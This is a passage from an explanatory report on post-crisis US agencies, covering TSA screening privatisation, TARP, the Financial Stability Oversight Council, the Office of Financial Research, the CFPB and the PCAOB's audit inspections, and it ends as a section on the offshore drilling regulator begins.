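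The Trump administration has requested $477 million in its fiscal year 2027 budget to privatise screening at all of the country's smaller airports. The screeners' union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), says 220 of about 440 airports would then have private screeners. TSA expects to cut more than 4,000 jobs and save $52 million, less than 1 percent of its budget. The main airline trade group opposes making small airports switch to contractors.

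In May TSA also launched a voluntary program called Gold+, which would have let contractors supply and maintain the screening technology as well as provide the staff. Supporters hoped this would get around slow federal purchasing. Tampa and Charleston opted in, and Des Moines showed interest. AFGE campaigned against the program and sued for records of how TSA had designed it.

TSA dropped Gold+ after three months, before any airport had switched. The decision came within hours of Tampa's announcement on August 24 that it would keep its federal screeners (Vasile (2026), in *TSA Scraps 'Gold+'*). The Senate had confirmed David Cummins, a former executive of the contractor Serco, as TSA's head that month. He promised an "evolved" Screening Partnership Program in place of Gold+. International Airport Review reports that the new version is meant to give companies a greater role at checkpoints,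 but TSA did not explain in its announcement how it would differ from the old one.

The existing private screening programme continues. In May GAO, which also rules on contract disputes, upheld an $803 million order for private screening at San Francisco's airport, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contractor Keeps $803 Million TSA San Francisco Task Order* (2026). The union AFGE marked the agency's anniversary in November with *TSA’s 25th Anniversary is Time to Renew Commitment to Federal Workers* (2026), recalling that Congress turned to federal employees after the attacks because it trusted them with the public's safety.

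## The financial bodies created after the 2008 crash

In October 2008, less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Congress gave the Treasury a $700 billion rescue fund and an office to run it. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 then set up a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system, a research office to supply it with data, and a bureau to protect consumers. The rescue programmes have ended, and they cost much less than early estimates suggested. The three bodies created in 2010 still exist, but the council has not used its main power since 2014, and the other two have been under threat of closure for much of the past two years.

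### The bank rescue fund

The Treasury first asked Congress for money to buy mortgage-related assets, with almost no conditions. The House rejected the plan on September 29, 2008, and share prices plunged. A few days later, Congress approved the core of the request, along with extra powers, some oversight and a number of unrelated tax breaks. Posner and Vermeule (2009), in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, argue that legislators in a crisis like this have no real choice but to trust the executive, because they know too little about the danger and the public wants fast action.

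The law's loose wording turned out to be useful. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) was expected to buy bad mortgage assets, but the law also let the Treasury secretary buy any other financial instrument if he thought it necessary for stability and had consulted the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Within two weeks the Treasury had switched to buying shares in banks, which was quicker because it didn't have to value the mortgage assets.

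The final accounts come from the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs. CBO (2024) put the total paid out at $444 billion and the net cost at $31 billion. The main programmes were:

| Programme | Paid out | Final result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in banks generally | $205 billion | $16 billion gain |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | $40 billion | $8 billion gain |
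| The insurer AIG | $68 billion | $15 billion cost |
| Car makers | $80 billion | $12 billion cost |
| Investment partnerships | $19 billion | $3 billion gain |
| Help for homeowners | $31 billion | $31 billion cost |

In early 2010 the expected cost was still $109 billion, according to CBO's *The Troubled Asset Relief Program*. The improvement owes a good deal to luck and to the Federal Reserve, whose lending and low interest rates helped the banks recover. CBO notes that the government took substantial financial risks and that the cost ended up near the low end of the possible range. The accounts also leave out any harm done by leading large firms to expect a rescue.

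TARP did worst at helping homeowners. In 2009 the Obama administration promised to help three to four million of them avoid foreclosure by lowering their monthly payments, but the main programme permanently modified well under two million mortgages. The Treasury had announced $50 billion for this work and paid out $31.4 billion. Nearly all of the money was grants, so spending the full amount would have raised TARP's total cost to about $50 billion. TARP therefore cost less partly because homeowners received less help than planned.

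Capacity probably explains the difference between the two programmes. A small office could buy shares in about 700 banks on standard terms. Changing a mortgage, however, meant checking a family's income and paperwork. The Treasury relied on the companies that collected mortgage payments to do this, but they lacked the staff and had little reason to do it well. Similarly, the TSA hired screeners on time but took much longer to train them.

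Congress also created a special inspector general for the fund. The first, Neil Barofsky, took office in December 2008, after the Treasury had paid well over $100 billion to banks. He became one of the mortgage programme's harshest critics. In his 2012 book *Bailout*, he recalled the Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, defending the programme by arguing partly that it spread foreclosures over time, which was easier on the banks.

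TARP is a partial exception to Higgs's view that emergency measures become entrenched. Dodd-Frank lowered its ceiling to $475 billion, and GAO's *Lifetime Cost* (2023) records that all its programmes had ended by September 30, 2023. Winding TARP down was easier because the law limited how long the Treasury could make new commitments, and because the banks wanted to repay the money to escape its restrictions on executives' pay.

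### A council of regulators

Before the crash, separate American agencies supervised banks, securities markets, derivatives and credit unions, while the states supervised insurers. None of them was responsible for the system as a whole. AIG exposed this gap. A division outside its ordinary insurance business had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt, and few officials understood how many banks depended on those guarantees.

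The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs. The other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal financial agencies and an independent insurance expert appointed by the president. The five nonvoting members are three state regulators and the directors of the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and Office of Financial Research.

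Most of the Council's powers are advisory. It can recommend that an agency tighten its rules, but the agency may refuse if it explains why. The exception is designation, which places a financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. The Council may designate a firm if its failure, or simply its size and its links to other firms, could threaten the country's financial stability. Under guidance the Council adopted in 2012, this worked as follows:

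1. Staff looked for firms with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt.
2. They studied those firms using information that regulators already had.
3. They told the remaining firms that they were under review and asked them for more information.
4. The Council voted on a proposed designation, offered the firm a hearing, and voted again. Each vote needed two-thirds of the serving voting members, including the Treasury secretary.
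5. The Council reviewed each designation every year, and the firm could challenge it in court.

With all ten seats filled, a designation therefore needs seven votes, and the Treasury secretary can block it alone. The Council is also small. U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*, a budget document for fiscal 2027, gives it 30 staff and about $15 million a year, including $4.5 million to reimburse another agency.

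### Four firms, designated and released

Nearly three years after the Act, the Council had still not designated any firm under this process. Insurance Journal (2013) reported in April that three firms were in the final stages and that business groups had already warned of lawsuits. The Council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. Prudential followed that September and MetLife in December 2014. All four designations had ended by October 2018, for different reasons.

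GE Capital is the best example of the Council's designation power working. In 2015 General Electric decided to sell most of the business, which cut GE Capital's assets by more than half and made it much less dependent on short-term borrowing. The Council released it from designation in June 2016. General Electric also had commercial reasons to get out of lending, but it openly wanted to escape the designation, and the Council's supporters had hoped for a smaller GE Capital.

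AIG was also much smaller by the time the Council released it in September 2017, though three members voted against the release. Prudential's release in October 2018 is harder to explain this way, because the company was still one of the country's largest insurers and had not remade itself as the other two had. Prudential had changed less than the Council's membership, which by then consisted mostly of President Trump's appointees. But the Council's insurance expert, Roy Woodall, had voted against designating Prudential in 2013, so doubts about the case were not just partisan.

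MetLife went to court. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down its designation on two main grounds:

- **Likelihood of distress.** In its 2012 guidance the Council had undertaken to consider how vulnerable a firm was to financial trouble. With MetLife it assumed the trouble and examined only the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
- **Cost.** The Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on a Supreme Court decision of the previous year, which had faulted the environmental regulator for ignoring costs when it decided whether to regulate power plants.

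The government replied to the first point that Congress had told the Council to ask what would happen if a firm got into distress, and that hardly anyone had thought AIG likely to fail before it did. This seems right as policy, but the Council still had to follow its own guidance. The law on costs was less clear. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 after the change of administration, so no higher court decided the case.

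New guidance in 2019 added both of Collyer's requirements to the process. Under it, the Council was also to address risky activities across an industry, through the existing regulators, before considering any single firm. The Biden administration removed these requirements in 2023. In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 version, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). *Back to the Future* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, describes the effect as a longer and narrower path to designation.

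The costs and benefits of designation are very hard to compare because the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. Suppose designation costs an insurer $100 million a year and the insurer's collapse would cost the country $100 billion. Designation is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of collapse by a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the result depends mainly on who has the burden of proof. Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups object in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* that the proposal will make it harder to designate dangerous firms. That is plainly the proposal's purpose, and the dispute is over whether the Council should designate firms at all.

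The Financial Stability Oversight Council had stopped reviewing nonbank companies for possible designation, even under the easier rules it adopted in 2023. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), conducted by the inspectors general of the member agencies, found that the committee on designations never met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council said it had not selected any company for review. The auditors accepted this explanation because two other committees were monitoring risks, and they suggested changing the charter. They declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate because the Council was about to replace it.

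### The Office of Financial Research

During the crash, senior officials discovered they lacked basic information about lending outside ordinary banks. Dodd-Frank therefore created the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury and let it demand data from any American financial institution on the Council's behalf. Fees on large financial firms pay for it.

The office had no confirmed director for about its first two and a half years. Richard Berner, formerly chief US economist at Morgan Stanley, then served from 2013 to 2017. The second confirmed director, Dino Falaschetti, left in 2022, and the Senate did not confirm President Biden's nominee to replace him. A confirmed director has led the office for only about half its existence.

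The best-known early work of the Office of Financial Research went badly. In September 2013, at the request of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, it published a report on asset managers, companies that invest other people's money through mutual funds and similar products. The report warned that in a panic investors might withdraw so much that funds would have to sell assets at falling prices, which would spread the losses. The industry objected that asset managers, unlike banks, do not own what they invest, and that the office had misused data. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these companies, invited public comment on the report, an unusual step for one agency to take with another's research. In 2014 the Council shifted its focus from individual asset managers to their products and activities.

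The report's central worry looks more justified in hindsight. Investors pulled very large sums out of bond funds in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve intervened to support the bond market. But no large asset manager came close to failing, so the episode is a stronger argument for regulating funds than for designating the companies that run them.

The office did better at collecting data. Much short-term lending in the United States takes place in the repo market, where a borrower hands over securities, usually Treasury bonds, as collateral for a loan that may last only overnight. Trouble in this market had helped bring down Lehman. According to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*, the office began collecting data in 2019 on repo loans that pass through a central clearing house. In 2022 it added loans made directly between two parties without a clearing house, which account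 for $4.6 trillion of a $12 trillion market. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses some of the office's data to calculate SOFR, the interest rate that replaced the discredited LIBOR as a benchmark for loans.

These are useful achievements, but they came nine and twelve years after the Act. The staff cuts of 2018 probably hindered the office's work. *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) reports that the workforce fell from 210 to 152 during that fiscal year, and that the office lost another 40 jobs soon after. It rebuilt its staff to 205 under Biden by January 2025, then lost almost half of them by that September.

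Republicans also tried to defund the office in the 2025 tax and spending bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a bill of that kind. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports that the administration went ahead with cuts anyway, and told staff in March 2026 that layoffs would reduce the office to about 70 people. Cutting the office does not reduce the deficit, because firms' fees fund it.

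Senator Tim Scott and other critics say the office duplicates work done elsewhere. They have a point about its general reports on financial risk, since the Federal Reserve publishes two a year and several international bodies publish their own. The argument is much weaker for the repo data, which nobody else was collecting. Feldberg argues in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* that the office matters most when finance is changing quickly. An office of 70 people can probably keep existing data flowing, but it is less likely to notice a new kind of lending and spend several years learning to measure it.

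### March 2020 and the bank failures of 2023

The new system has faced two serious tests. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors rushed to sell even Treasury bonds, normally the safest thing to hold in a crisis. The sellers included hedge funds that had bought the bonds with money borrowed in the repo market. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of Treasury bonds within a month to calm the market.

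The Council's record here is poor, although it had seen the risks. It had discussed hedge funds' borrowing for years, but the research office had only just started collecting repo data and was still two years from covering the part of the market without a clearing house. The Council had also pressed the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2012 to make money market funds safer, but could not make it adopt a good solution. The Commission's 2014 rules let funds block withdrawals when their cash ran low, and in 2020 investors apparently rushed to get out before funds could do so. The Federal Reserve had to support these funds, as the government had in 2008, and the Commission dropped the rule on blocking withdrawals in 2023.

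The failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic in 2023 are weaker evidence against it, because the power to designate other firms did not apply to banks. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, its supervisor, had noticed serious weaknesses but admitted in its review that it had not acted forcefully enough. Congress had also contributed in 2018 by raising the size at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, which was more than Silicon Valley Bank's total of about $209 billion.

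The Council's job includes responding to emerging threats. Still, three of the four largest bank failures in American history have happened during its existence, all within two months. To protect all deposits at the first two banks, the government used an older procedure that involved the Federal Reserve, the deposit insurer and the Treasury secretary but gave the Council no formal role.

### Did the Council fail, or did Congress make it weak?

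Congress could have created something stronger. In November 2009 Senator Christopher Dodd proposed a separate agency for financial stability with an independent chairman, and a single regulator for all banks. Neither made it into the final Dodd-Frank Act, which abolished only one significant regulator and put the rest on a committee, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where each could protect its own authority. Tom Ridge had a similar problem as White House homeland security coordinator in 2001, although the Council, unlike his office, was created by statute and has one power that firms fear.

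Most of the Council's weakness therefore seems to come from its design. The most damaging part is probably the Treasury secretary's veto over designations, which ties the power to designate to whoever holds the White House. The Council has switched its guidance back and forth since 2019 as the presidency changed hands, so a firm facing designation has good reason to delay the process until the next election.

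But the Council's design does not fully explain its record. The Council took three years to designate its first firms and lost the MetLife case partly because it had ignored its own guidance. From 2021 to 2024, under a secretary sympathetic to its mission, it made designation easier but then designated no firms. Its defenders can argue that the threat of designation alone may discipline firms, but that argument gets weaker the longer the Council goes without using the power.

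On September 29, 2026, the Council heard that the financial system remained resilient and approved a $9.3 million budget for its own office and that of its insurance expert, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). The budget was about 11 percent below the Treasury's earlier estimate for the year. Neither the insurance expert nor a director of the research office is listed as attending the July or September meetings. In July the Council was still working on its designation guidance, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and the account of the September meeting does not mention the guidance. The research office had no confirmed director when Kutler wrote in April. U.S. Treasury's *Office of Financial Research* budgets for 72 staff in both 2026 and 2027, with spending falling from $100.5 million in 2025 to $62 million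 in 2027.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The third body, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), had nearly everything the Council lacked. Congress gave it one mission, protecting people who borrow, save and make payments, and transferred to it powers that several agencies had neglected. It can write rules, inspect banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and take lenders to court. It can also inspect mortgage and payday lenders of any size, many of which no federal agency had examined before.

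Supporters of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to protect it from hostile politicians, much as Moe would have predicted. The bureau had a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause, and its money came from the Federal Reserve rather than Congress's annual spending bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* shows the cap on these transfers rising from $598 million in 2013 to $823 million in 2025.

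The bureau used its powers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who first proposed it, credits it with returning more than $21 billion to consumers, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB*. Warren is the bureau's chief advocate, and her figure leaves out what lenders spent complying with its rules, some of which they presumably passed on to customers. Even so, the Council can't point to a comparable result.

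The protections proved less solid. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director at will, though in 2024 it upheld the funding arrangement. Having a single director then became a weakness, because one hostile appointee could halt the work. A commission might have changed course more slowly, but perhaps not by much, since in 2025 Trump also dismissed commissioners at other agencies whom the law was supposed to protect from removal.

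In February 2025 the acting heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered staff to stop work, dismissed 182 employees and moved to cancel almost all of the bureau's 525 contracts. In April they tried to lay off about 87 percent of its 1,623 employees. Unions and states sued, and courts reversed the dismissals and blocked the layoffs. Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the bureau's inspector general, reports that the bureau's system forwarded no consumer complaints to companies for more than two weeks in February 2025. Staff didn't find out until March, because those who would have noticed had been ordered not to work.

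The courts could protect some of the bureau's functions better than others. Dodd-Frank requires the bureau to handle complaints, and leadership restored the complaints call centre after one day. But the Act sets no minimum number of inspections or investigations, so although judges could keep employees in their jobs, they had little basis for ordering them to pursue any particular lender. The bureau opened two new enforcement investigations from February 2025 to January 2026, but it spent about $550 million in the 13 months from January 2025, mostly on salaries. American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* reports that the bureau stopped inspecting non-bank lenders.

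Congress also cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half in 2025. A new plan would remove about half of the remaining staff. In June 2026 an appeals court sent it back to the judge who had blocked the first plan (Bloomberg Government, *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings*, 2026). Russell Vought, the acting director behind these plans, left in August when his term ran out, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, replaced him (Berry, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*, 2026).

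The Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson's nomination as permanent director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on September 17 in a party-line vote, sending it to the full Senate (Williams (2026), in *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). Although a confirmed director would normally strengthen an agency, Johnson's confirmation would also remove the staff's main protection, because in July the bureau and its union agreed, with the judge's approval, to pause mass layoffs only until the Senate confirms a director (Berry (2026), in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

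## The audit regulator created after Enron

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created in 2002, has a narrower job than the financial bodies created in 2010. It inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Researchers can measure its effects more easily than those of airport screening or disaster relief, because auditors issue thousands of opinions a year and the Board began inspecting different firms at different times, which provides comparison groups. Most of the researchers' evidence suggests that inspections improved audits, but the Board's recent results are harder to interpret.

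### Enron, WorldCom and the end of peer review

A listed company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor checks them, for example by confirming bank balances and testing whether recorded sales took place. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion, but the company pays for it and can replace the auditor the following year. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

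Before 2002 the auditing profession policed itself. It paid for a system in which each large firm was reviewed by another firm every three years. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report at about the time Enron collapsed. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December, and the public learned the next month that Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents.

Enron alone might not have produced a strong law. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, while the accounting profession lobbied against Senator Paul Sarbanes's tougher one. On June 25, the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which made its profits look much larger. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill by 97 to 0 within three weeks, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30. The second scandal evidently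 ended the opposition, but Sarbanes had held ten hearings and written his bill before WorldCom's admission.

The Act let the Board set auditing standards, inspect firms and punish them. Listed companies pay most of the Board's costs through a compulsory fee. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the Board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and must approve the Board's standards and budget.

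In October 2002 the SEC chose William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, to chair the Board. It soon came out that Webster had led the audit committee of a small company accused of fraud, and that the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, had not told the other commissioners this before they voted. Both men resigned in November, before the Board was operating.

The Board began limited inspections of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) in June 2003, only 18 months after Enron's bankruptcy. The Board needed the firms' consent because it had not yet registered them. Full inspections followed in 2004.

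### How an inspection works

The Board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick a few audits at random but choose most for their risk. They consider the company's size and industry, any operations in certain emerging markets, and the audit firm's earlier results. They usually examine only the riskier parts of each audit.

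An inspector who finds a problem raises it with the auditors in writing. If the problem is serious and the auditors don't answer it satisfactorily, it goes into Part I.A of the inspection report, which covers audits in which the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence" for its opinion. For instance, an auditor might have relied on a sales report from the client's computer system without checking that the report was complete.

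A deficient audit does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counted only one company that had to correct its accounts among 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025. Auditors often complain that inspectors penalise missing paperwork or reasonable differences of judgement. The Board replies that its staff considered and rejected that defence for every deficiency it published.

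The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to send the Board its objections. It can then ask the SEC to review the findings. The published report names the audit firm but not the companies whose audits were deficient. The Board publishes its criticisms of the firm's internal quality control only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months.

This secrecy gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but it makes the reports less useful to investors, who cannot tell whether a particular company's audit was deficient. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied 483 inspection reports and found that bad ones did not reduce a firm's market share, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Pressure to improve therefore comes mainly from the Board rather than from clients.

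### Deficiency rates

The rates below are the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The figures up to 2024 come from the PCAOB and Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. The 2025 figure comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four |
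|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The Board was still issuing 2025 reports on other firms in the autumn of 2026. BDO and Grant Thornton, the two largest firms after the Big Four, had rates of 34 and 33 percent that year.

None of these figures is the deficiency rate for all audits, because inspectors focus on the audits most likely to have problems. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky. If 30 percent of the risky audits and 5 percent of the others are deficient, the rate for all audits is 7.5 percent. Inspectors who choose 50 risky audits and 10 others would report about 26 percent. If they chose 30 of each the next year, the reported rate would fall to 17.5 percent even though the firm's work had not changed.

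Deficiency rates also depend on how hard inspectors look. In 2010 the Board told them to concentrate on auditors' tests of internal controls, the checks a company runs on its own figures. The share of inspected Big Four audits with deficiencies in this area rose from about 4 percent that year to 33 percent in 2013. The firms' work is very unlikely to have become that much worse in three years.

### What inspections changed

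The best evidence on investors comes from Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should move further when the company reports unexpected profits or losses. The study therefore estimated a relationship of this form:

*unusual share-price movement over three days = a + b × earnings surprise*

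An earnings surprise is the difference between a company's reported earnings per share and the median analyst's forecast. After the Board began inspecting the large audit firms, the share prices of their American clients responded almost 20 percent more strongly to a surprise of a given size, relative to a comparison group of foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the Board did not yet inspect. A surprise that used to move a share price by 5 percent would now move it by nearly 6 percent.

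Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect at about the same time and could also have raised investors' confidence. But the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from the Act's new audits of internal controls, and former Andersen clients did not account for it. The Board took three years to reach the smaller American audit firms, so Gipper and colleagues also compared clients of inspected firms with clients of small firms still waiting for their first inspection. Again, *b* rose after an inspection. This comparison better isolates the effect of inspections, because all the companies were American and few of the Act's other provisions started at the same time.

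The study measures what investors believed, which is not quite the same as whether audits improved. Two of its three authors had held research or advisory posts at the Board, though the Board did not fund the work.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied 13,933 audit opinions on companies' internal controls for 2010 to 2013. Of these, 409 were adverse, the opinion an auditor must issue after finding a serious weakness in a client's controls. By then the Board inspected every American audit firm with listed clients, so the study had no uninspected group and compared firms that had received harsher reports with those that had received milder ones. It allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

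Audit firms issued more adverse opinions after a harsh report. When the deficiency rate for internal-control work rose from 2.7 to 38.5 percent, the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0 to 5.2 percent. Criticism of other parts of a firm's audits had no such effect. Companies whose accounts later proved wrong also received more adverse opinions, so auditors were not just being cautious with other companies. Audit fees also rose, which suggests the firms did more work.

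But the same study also found that, among Big Four clients whose accounts later needed correcting, the share that had originally received an adverse opinion on their internal controls fell from 19.9 percent in 2005 to 3.8 percent in 2010, although the Board was inspecting the Big Four every year. By 2013, after three years of special attention, the share had recovered only to 9.0 percent.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors the Board could inspect with those it could not, a comparison that American data do not allow. The Board is supposed to inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments, including China's for many years, refused to let it in. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, than auditors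 in countries that barred the Board. The two groups did not differ noticeably before inspections began. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, and more frequent warnings are not necessarily more accurate, but the threat of inspection is the most natural explanation.

Each study has a different gap, but their results agree, so the Board probably improved audits. None of them shows that the improvement was worth the cost.

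### Signs of capture

The Board's worst scandal involved KPMG, which had done poorly in inspections. In 2015 KPMG hired a Board employee who brought confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. KPMG received more lists over the next two years, some from a person who still worked at the Board. KPMG partners used them to review and improve those audit files before the inspectors arrived. The Board had not detected the leak when KPMG reported it in 2017, after someone inside the firm raised concerns. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams.

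*The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, a study of firms' internal reviews, found that teams put extra work into audits they expected reviewers to choose, then returned to their old level of effort after a good rating. A firm with the Board's list of audits to be inspected could therefore get better inspection results without improving the rest of its audits.

The leak shows that the regulator's security was weak and that jobs at the audit firms attracted its staff. It is doubtful evidence of capture, because a firm that controlled the regulator would have had little need to steal its plans.

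The early fines are better evidence. The Board did not penalise a Big Four firm until December 2007, when it fined Deloitte $1 million. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the Board had reported 808 deficient audits by the American Big Four and fined those firms a total of $6.5 million. That is about $8,000 per deficient audit, a trivial amount for firms of this size.

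The Board's leaders have answered that they use inspections mainly to make firms correct their work. They also pointed out that the Act keeps disciplinary hearings secret until they end, which gives firms a reason to prolong them, and they repeatedly asked Congress to change this. DeFond and Lennox provide some support for the Board's use of inspections, since they found that audits improved after critical reports that led to no fine. But the Board could have fined firms more under the same law, and it later did, including a $25 million fine in 2024 against KPMG's Dutch firm for cheating on training exams.

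Staff move between the Board and the firms, and some of this is unavoidable because inspectors have to know how to audit. The more serious concern is that the current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for Ernst & Young.

### The SEC's control of the Board

Congress had allowed the SEC to dismiss the Board's members only for good cause. A free-market group and a small Nevada audit firm that had received a critical inspection challenged this restriction, and in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in their favor. The president was also understood to need good cause to dismiss an SEC commissioner, and the Court held that two layers of protection left him with too little control. It struck down the protection for Board members but left the Board's powers intact.

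The ruling made the Board much easier to redirect. The SEC removed the Board's chairman in 2021, under President Biden, and forced out his successor, Erica Williams, in 2025, under President Trump. By August 2026 the SEC had replaced all but one of the members.

Congress came close to abolishing the Board. In April 2025 the House Financial Services Committee considered a draft that would move the Board's work into the SEC, as CPA Practice Advisor reported. The House passed the proposal as part of its tax and spending bill, but the Senate dropped it after the parliamentarian objected. She also objected to the cuts to the Office of Financial Research.

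The Board has since shrunk and become less strict. Its budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, with pay cuts of 52 percent for the chairman and 42 percent for the other members (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). It has adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve, and plans to focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). It also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

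The new members also want inspectors to judge a firm's whole system of quality control instead of concentrating on individual audits (Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Inspectors could then find the causes of bad audits sooner. But the Act keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year, so the public may learn less about what inspectors find.

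Amid these changes, the Big Four's deficiency rate fell sharply in 2025, to 8 percent. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the Board for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains all of the fall. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 percent. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 to 5 percent in one year. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, with Ernst & Young's last, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the Board or the SEC to remove findings, but he admits that this is speculation.

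The fall may have innocent explanations. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates also fell sharply at BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence. The Big Four had started improving under the previous leadership, and the Board's acting chairman reported better preliminary results in 2025, before Logothetis arrived. Still, a fall this steep needs explaining, and the Board published no analysis with the 2025 results, though it had published one the year before.

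The law prevents the Board from releasing the draft reports that could settle the matter, but the firms may show them to their clients' audit committees. Kramer thinks the secrecy rules would not stop Congress from demanding the drafts. Democrats will have the power to do that in both chambers from January 2027.

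## Splitting the offshore drilling regulator after Deepwater Horizon

Congress created the audit board because no public body was inspecting auditors, but offshore drilling already had a federal regulator when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers. Within a month, the Obama administration ordered that regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), to be split into three bodies. The new rules and money that followed the explosion probably did more for safety than the split. In July 2026, the Interior Department merged two of the three back together.

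### One agency with three jobs

MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties on oil and gas, and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. It too was created after a crisis, though a slower one. Until 1982 the US Geological Survey, an agency of scientists, collected the royalties. An independent panel concluded that the Survey was costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year and could not stop companies from taking oil without declaring it. James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created MMS to do the job properly. He also gave it all the department's offshore leasing and safety work, which the Survey and another agency had fought over. Christopher Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* reports that the plan had broad support, and that most critics asked only why Watt had not merged more.

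The revenue staff worked in Colorado and were mostly accountants and business specialists. The engineers, inspectors and leasing staff worked in and around New Orleans, in one closely knit programme. Royalty collection therefore had little day-to-day connection with safety work, while leasing overlapped with it a great deal.

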